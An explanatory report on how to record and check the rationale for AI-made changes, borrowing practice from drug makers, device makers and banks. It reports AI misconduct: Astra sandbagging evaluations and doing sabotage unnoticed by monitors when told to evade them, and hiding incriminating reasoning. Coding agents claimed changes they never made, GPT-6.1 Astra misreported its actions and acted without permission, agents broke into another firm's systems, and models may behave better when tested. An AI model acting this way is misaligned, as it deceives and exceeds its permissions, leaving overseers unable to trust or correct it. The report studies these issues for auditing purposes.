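*Lie to Me* cites a finding that a model's working notes may be more faithful than its visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in openly available models. This is another reason to keep the agent's log as well as its summary.

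Researchers are also trying to check a model's stated reasons against its internal computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the computation at each step of the reasoning into words, then train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. They report that the method carries over to different datasets and types of model. It could eventually give an inspector something like the known weight, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial coding agent usually don't have.

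### What OpenAI found with Astra

The written reasoning of newer models may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

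OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Forkast, a news site, reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack, another news site, quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks, without its monitors noticing. These results came largely from tests with such instructions, so they don't show that Astra evades monitoring in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

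That last comparison is somewhat hard to interpret. OpenAI's internal monitors read the models' reasoning along with their actions. If the monitors in the simulation did too, some of the fall in flags could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

The main problem for change records is that a log is most valuable as evidence when the model doesn't adapt it to a reader. Telling the model to "explain your decisions for the auditor" could make the log clearer but weaken it as evidence of what drove the decisions. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

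### Do the descriptions match the code?

It's much easier to check whether an AI system describes its change correctly than whether it gives the true reason for it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to popular public projects. Their software scored how well each description matched the code, for instance by checking whether a request that mentioned new tests had changed any test files.

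The software flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as matching poorly. To test the software, the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. About 74% of the descriptions it flagged in that sample were mismatched, and it found about 55% of all the mismatched ones. If those rates held for the full set, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be mismatched. The true number could be higher, because the score may miss subtle errors and the 1.7% figure ignores descriptions that were only partly wrong.

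The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. The researchers then classified 432 descriptions that were partly or completely wrong. The agent claimed a change it hadn't made in 45.4% of them, left out significant changes in 22%, and used placeholder or generic text in 18.8%.

Some of these were probably unfinished tasks, since the researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all. People accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or the code may also have been worse. People still merged 115 changes whose descriptions the software had flagged.

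At the 1.7% rate, a company that receives 1,000 AI-made changes a day would get about 17 flagged descriptions a day. A change that the description omits is probably more dangerous than one it claims but the AI never made. If the pharmacy's agent claims to have added a test that doesn't exist, a reviewer can discover this by looking for the test. But if the agent also changes how the program rounds doses without mentioning it, a reviewer who relies on the description won't know to look.

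*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more reassuring. It used a language model trained on code to score how closely descriptions resembled the changes they described. Agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929, so agents' descriptions seemed at least as good.

But resemblance is a weak test of truth. "Adds a check for expired medicines" would resemble code about expiry dates even if the code contained no such check. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with a different model, and it flagged 60% of all pull requests. In the hand-labelled sample, only about 8% of the descriptions it flagged were mismatched.

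Confirming that a description matches the code does not confirm the reason given for the change. "Cuts the waiting limit to five seconds because the database replies within three" could describe the code exactly and still give a false reason.

### What regulators require so far

The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) letter concerned AI-written procedures and specifications, not reasons for changes. It requires a person to review such documents but does not require a record of the model version, the logs or how the AI arrived at its text.

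An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) thought the FDA's letter to Purolea didn't mean that the agency opposed AI. The FDA had other serious concerns about the company, including insects in the building and products released without tests for microbes.

Under the FDA's 2018 guidance, a company that has validated a system for producing manufacturing records must still show that a particular record from that system contains the right calculations. This principle fits AI-written records well, because a coding agent's good average score wouldn't show that a particular rationale is correct.

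In July 2025 the European Commission began consulting on three related texts (*Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*): Chapter 4 on documentation, Annex 11 on computer systems, and a proposed new Annex 22 on AI.

The draft of Chapter 4 makes risk-based control of data a central requirement and clarifies the rules on electronic records and signatures (GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*). The draft of Annex 11 would require tamper-evident audit trails that link each action to a user (GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*). Like a bank's log of code changes, such a trail wouldn't record the reason for each action.

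Annex 22 could have a larger effect. The draft stated that generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical manufacturing applications (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*). That sentence did not settle whether writing a change rationale is critical. PIC/S judges how critical data is by the decision it influences and its effect on the product. By that test, the rationale for a new tablet ingredient would probably be critical, and one for a new warehouse cleaning rota would not.

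Many respondents to the consultation opposed banning particular technologies and preferred rules based on risk, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The EMA has been reassessing Annex 22's restriction on language models and planned a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The agency's inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to the software vendor Scilife. The annex was still a draft on 19 October, when another vendor, IntuitionLabs, updated its *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), so the restriction may change before it takes effect.

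US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, so banks have no equivalent rule to wait for.

### Claims that anyone can test

A company can avoid much of this problem by requiring the rationale to predict what the change will affect and what it will leave unchanged. Someone can then check those predictions regardless of why the AI system made the change. The predictions should be recorded before the tests run, as a drug maker's acceptance criteria are.

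In the pharmacy, the agent's rationale might predict that the longest freeze will fall to five seconds, that failed orders will stay at or below 0.5%, and that the nightly stock count will take as long as before. An engineer records a busy Monday morning with 2,000 orders and replays it through both versions of the program, then runs the stock count with each. The invented results look like this:

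| Prediction | Old version | New version | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest freeze falls to 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Failed orders stay at or below 0.5% | 8 orders (0.4%) | 58 orders (2.9%) | No |
| Stock count takes the same time | 41 minutes | 41 minutes | Yes |

The second prediction fails because the slow replies come mostly on busy mornings. The monthly figure of 99% was correct, but it didn't show this pattern. The reviewer can now reject the five-second limit. If the agent had written only that the limit "leaves enough room", the reviewer might have compared the 99% figure with the logs, found it correct and approved the change.

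Predictions about what will stay the same are easy to leave out but often the most useful. In the ventilator case, testing a prediction that the valve's cage would last as long as before could have exposed the fault.

A prediction must also be able to fail if the reason is wrong. The pump test at 70 kPa would have passed whatever had caused the alarms. If a slow database causes the pharmacy's freezes, the freezes should coincide with slow replies in the logs and should not happen mainly on two old computers at the front desk.

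When the author is an AI, a company can also test the explanation directly. *Position* (2026), a paper about making language models more self-consistent, describes a method in which researchers change the factors the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. The pharmacy could give a fresh copy of the agent the same task with the logs altered so that the database usually takes eight seconds to reply. If the copy still chooses five seconds, the reply times probably weren't decisive.

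A company can't run this test on a human engineer, who would remember the first decision. With an AI agent, the company would need to repeat the test several times, because the agent's output varies, and do it again when the vendor updates the model. The result would apply only to the factor the company altered. This is probably too much work for a minor change, but reasonable for a sample of the agent's rationales or for one change that could hurt patients.

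Predictions also have limits. The car-loan model's predictions take a year to check. Nobody can test for an effect that neither the agent nor the reviewer thought of, like the impurity in valsartan. Checking predictions is also better at catching mistakes than concealment. An agent trying to hide something could make only predictions it knew would come true, so a person should add some of their own and prevent the agent from accessing those tests.

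## What would a change record for AI-made work contain?

A change record for AI-made work could take nearly all its fields from the records that drug makers, device makers and banks keep, though none of the three uses the full set. Drug makers have the fullest rules on a change's side effects and on checks after the change, and device makers have the fullest rules on linking a change to its tests. Until April 2026, US banks had the fullest rules on rejected alternatives. Filling in every field for a corrected label would waste effort, so a company would complete the full record only for changes that its triage ranks as riskier.

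### A one-number change

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer nurses' questions about medicines. Software called the training pipeline collects web pages and cleans them before the model learns from them. One filter drops every page in which more than 10% of the characters are digits, because most such pages are price lists or phone directories.

Nurses complain that the model gets doses wrong. An AI agent investigates, finds that the filter also drops dose tables, and proposes raising the limit from 10% to 20%. The edit changes a single number, but 20,000 more pages would reach the model. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

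| Field | Borrowed from | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | PIC/S checklist | 37 complaints in May, with links. The model gets 350 of 500 dosage test questions right (70%). |
| Purpose | PIC/S checklist | Get more dose tables into the training data, so that the model gets more doses right |
| Alternatives rejected | 2011 US banking guidance | Removing the filter; exempting three official medicines sites |
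| Predicted effects | PIC/S checklist | About 12,000 dose tables and 8,000 junk pages get through. The dosage score reaches 75%. The general nursing score stays at 84%. |
| Impact on other components, and concurrent changes | Annex 15, ISO 13485, PIC/S checklist | 40 pages contain answers to test questions: blocked. Change to the duplicate remover: postponed. |
| Acceptance criteria, set beforehand | Q10, PIC/S checklist | Dated 3 June, before the trial: dosage score at least 75%, general score at least 83%, no more mistakes on children's doses than now |
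| Test links | Device makers' traceability matrix | Filter linked to three tests. Trial results: 78%, 84%, and 24 mistakes on children's doses (27 before). |
| Independent challenge | US banking guidance | Tom Adeyemi, from another team: two findings, one new test |
| Named approver | Qualified Person | Ana Reis, responsible for the nursing model: trial on 4 June, full training on 18 June |
| Check afterwards | EU good manufacturing practice, Chapter 1 | 1 October: compare complaints per 1,000 dosage questions with May, and read 200 answers for stray prices |
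| Way back | ISO 13485, in part | An engineer rehearsed restoring the old filter and model in 20 minutes. A list shows everything trained on the new data. |

The company would also attach the agent's exact version, instructions and log, which it needs for a trustworthy record under ALCOA+. Reis signs twice because training the full model is expensive. She first approves a small trial model, then decides on the full run once she has the trial results.

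Undoing the change is harder here than for ordinary software. If the company restores the old limit, the model keeps whatever it learned from the extra pages, so the company has to restore the old model too. It may also have used the new model to write training examples for another one. The closest equivalent to this field in the three industries is ISO 13485's requirement that device makers consider devices they have already delivered. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines go further. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, they recommend that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, and remove the effects.

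### The three hardest fields

Three of the fields are easy to fill with text that looks fine and helps nobody:

| Field | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives rejected | "Considered other limits. 20% gives the best balance." | "No filter: lets in another 40,000 pages, and only one in a sample of 200 was a dose table. Exempting three official sites: recovers 2,000 of the 12,000 tables. Both trials are in the log for 2 June." |
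| Impact and concurrent changes | "No impact on other components. No conflicts." | "Searched the 20,000 pages for all 500 test questions. 40 pages contain answers to 200 of them; now blocked. Searched open changes on 3 June: another agent wants the duplicate remover to ignore digits. Postponed until after the trial." |
| Independent challenge | "A second AI agent reviewed the change and agreed." | "Adeyemi compared the complaints with the dropped pages. 29 concern medicines whose tables the filter dropped. Eight don't, so this change won't fix them. Most recovered tables are for adults, so he asked for a test of children's doses. Reis added it." |

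An AI agent can easily invent a rejected alternative after it has finished. The strong entry is harder to invent because a reviewer can check the log for both trials. But the agent compared only filters, perhaps because somebody had asked it to improve the training data. Reis might point out that a model that looked up doses in an official database wouldn't need to learn them. The approver should therefore add at least one alternative that the agent didn't consider, even if it turns out to cost too much.

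The impact entry matters most in this example. The old filter had been keeping out lists of exam answers by accident, because they are full of numbers, and no document would have mentioned this among its functions. Suppose the 40 pages had gone in, and the model had memorised the 200 answers but learned nothing else about doses. It would have got those 200 questions right, plus 70% of the other 300, for a comfortable pass with 410 out of 500, or 82%. Someone reading a random sample of 200 of the 20,000 new pages would have missed all 40 about two times in three. The search needs software, and a person had to think of running it.

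If the duplicate remover ignored digits, it would treat two dose tables that differed only in their numbers as copies and delete one. It would then remove many of the tables that the filter had let in. Both changes could pass their own tests, and the engineers might conclude that dose tables don't help.

Adeyemi's entry is strong because it changed something. His finding about the eight complaints will also be useful in October, when Reis should expect some complaints to continue even if the change worked as planned.

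### What software can fill in and check

Software can fill in the factual parts of the record more reliably than a person copying them over. These parts include links to the complaints, the list of open changes, the test results and dates, who signed, and which later models were trained on the data.

The release system can also check that the team set its criteria before the trial, that the linked tests ran on the version being released, and that the approver isn't the person who asked for the change. It could reject a "no impact" entry that has no search attached. At the later check, it could count complaints and compare the predictions with the results.

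People still have to decide whether the purpose is worth the risk, whether the criteria measure what nurses need, and whether the challenge was serious. An AI system can draft these entries, and it may think of side effects that people would miss. The check afterwards also needs some judgement, because if complaints halve by October, the model may have improved or the nurses may have stopped reporting problems.

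### What AI developers record now

OpenAI proposed something similar for AI companies on 29 September 2026, two months after its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Before a training run, staff would write a safety case, the kind of structured argument that failed for the Nimrod aircraft. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, IT之家 reported. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's outline also includes audits, the ability to roll back, and dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why.

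The proposal would cover most of the record's fields, but for a whole training run instead of a single change. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it applies only to reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on tasks it attempts. The nurses' filter works on pages that the model reads, so the proposal would not cover it.

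OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it's hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One difficulty is that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the deployment of a system, but a safety case for a training run has to be about a model that doesn't exist yet. thezvi thinks the full list would be far ahead of current practice, but wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

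OpenAI has since gone beyond a proposal, reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to public release. It also said that these requirements slow its releases.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most advanced models, a group the drafters expected to include about five to 15 companies. These companies must justify why a model's most serious risks are acceptable. If a company deliberately changes a model on the market in a way that materially undermines that justification, for example through further training that makes it more capable, it must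 complete a full risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk work. When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing.

Each updated report comes with a changelog of how and why the company updated it. This is close to a change rationale, but a company could write "the model now scores higher on cyber tests" without explaining why it wanted a more capable model. The company also describes in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems. This is the closest these commitments come to covering who or what makes the changes. In a separate chapter, all providers of general-purpose models commit to keeping their documentation up to date, according to ETO's *General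 Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

The record would also be more useful if it listed foreseeable conditions under which the justification for a change may stop holding. OpenAI does this when it justifies a risk as acceptable, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it meets these duties. For the nurses' filter, the condition might be that junk comes to outnumber dose tables among the recovered pages. If the web filled up with machine-written price lists, a later engineer would then know to reopen the decision.

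A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the report includes the release date, intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Mayer Brown's list does not include the reason for the modification. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

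OpenAI's framework, which it wrote to meet both the EU and the Californian rules, covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A model that occasionally gives a nurse the wrong dose would probably not be covered, however many patients it harmed in separate incidents.

### The case for transfer, and four objections

The best reason to borrow from these industries is that they already have approvers who didn't do the work themselves. A Qualified Person certifies tablets that other people pressed, and a bank's reviewer assesses a model that somebody else built. Past failures in these industries also correspond to fields in the record. Zhejiang Huahai needed a better search for unintended effects of its change. Guidant needed to state truthfully why it made its change and to plan for devices already in stock. JPMorgan needed reviewers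 who could refuse approval.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in 2026, argued that AI companies operate with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation and should rely on experts from such fields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He was mainly concerned about losing control of AI systems, so his argument gives only general support for using a form to record a change to a data filter.

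A tablet has a fixed specification, but much AI work doesn't. Nobody can write the equivalent of "80% of the drug within 30 minutes" for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Device makers partly solve this problem by turning a vague need into a test, such as coiling a catheter fifty times. When even that is impossible, a company can compare the new version with the old one, which doesn't require a complete description of a good product. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release. Its head of safety systems said that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Comparison works well for the nurses' filter and for most changes to existing software. It works less well for a new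 feature, which has no earlier version, and it covers only the behaviour that somebody measures.

The second objection is that inspectors can close a drug factory, while nobody inspects most AI-made changes. This is less of a problem in industries that already have inspectors. The FDA, for example, treated Purolea's AI-written procedures like any others. Elsewhere, a company can invite outsiders to inspect its work. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the assessors' access to be less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,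 had promised in September.

Invited assessors don't have an inspector's power to shut something down, and OpenAI doesn't seem to want the US government to have it. Its 2026 policy blueprint proposed that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. On 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits, under which developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). These limits resemble acceptance criteria for a whole industry. But OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce them, and outsiders can't verify the figures it has published for its preferred measure, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Η OpenAI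 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

So the reply mostly fails outside regulated industries. The maker of the nurses' model might keep good records only if its customers insisted. A hospital's contract could give it the right to read the record of any change affecting doses, and to stop paying if there isn't one.

Another objection, that the old rules assume an author who fears punishment, is only partly true, because the heaviest duties fall on those who approve changes. The Qualified Person, the factory's quality unit and the British senior manager can all be held responsible for changes they didn't write, and OpenAI's guidelines similarly put the responsibility on managers. But fear also stops some risky changes before review, because a worried engineer drops a risky idea without telling anybody. Suppose engineers have 100 harmful ideas and drop 60 themselves.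 If reviewers stop 80% of the other 40, eight get through. If an AI agent proposes all 100 and the reviewers are just as good, 20 get through.

A company can replace some of that caution by requiring changes to pass tests before review and by tightly limiting what the agent may touch. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically, according to The Indian Express. These measures would stop a lot of careless work, but they are less likely to stop an idea that an experienced engineer would drop because it feels wrong, when no test covers the concern.

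The hardest objection to answer is that a fluent author can meet the requirements of any form. An AI agent could have written all three weak entries above in faultless prose and at much greater length. The best defence is to build the record from evidence that the agent can't write or edit, such as test results, dates and the log of what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra has given unreliable accounts of its own actions, which is a good reason to take the actions from the log. For the same purpose, OpenAI suggests storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary work, so OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress.

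This defence works against false claims that somebody can measure, but it does little about omissions. thezvi worries about the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines, presumably because a list of risks leaves out any that nobody thought of. The nurses' filter has the same weakness. If neither the agent nor Adeyemi had thought to search the new pages for test questions, every entry in the record could have been true and properly signed, and a model that had learned nothing about doses could still have passed with 82%.
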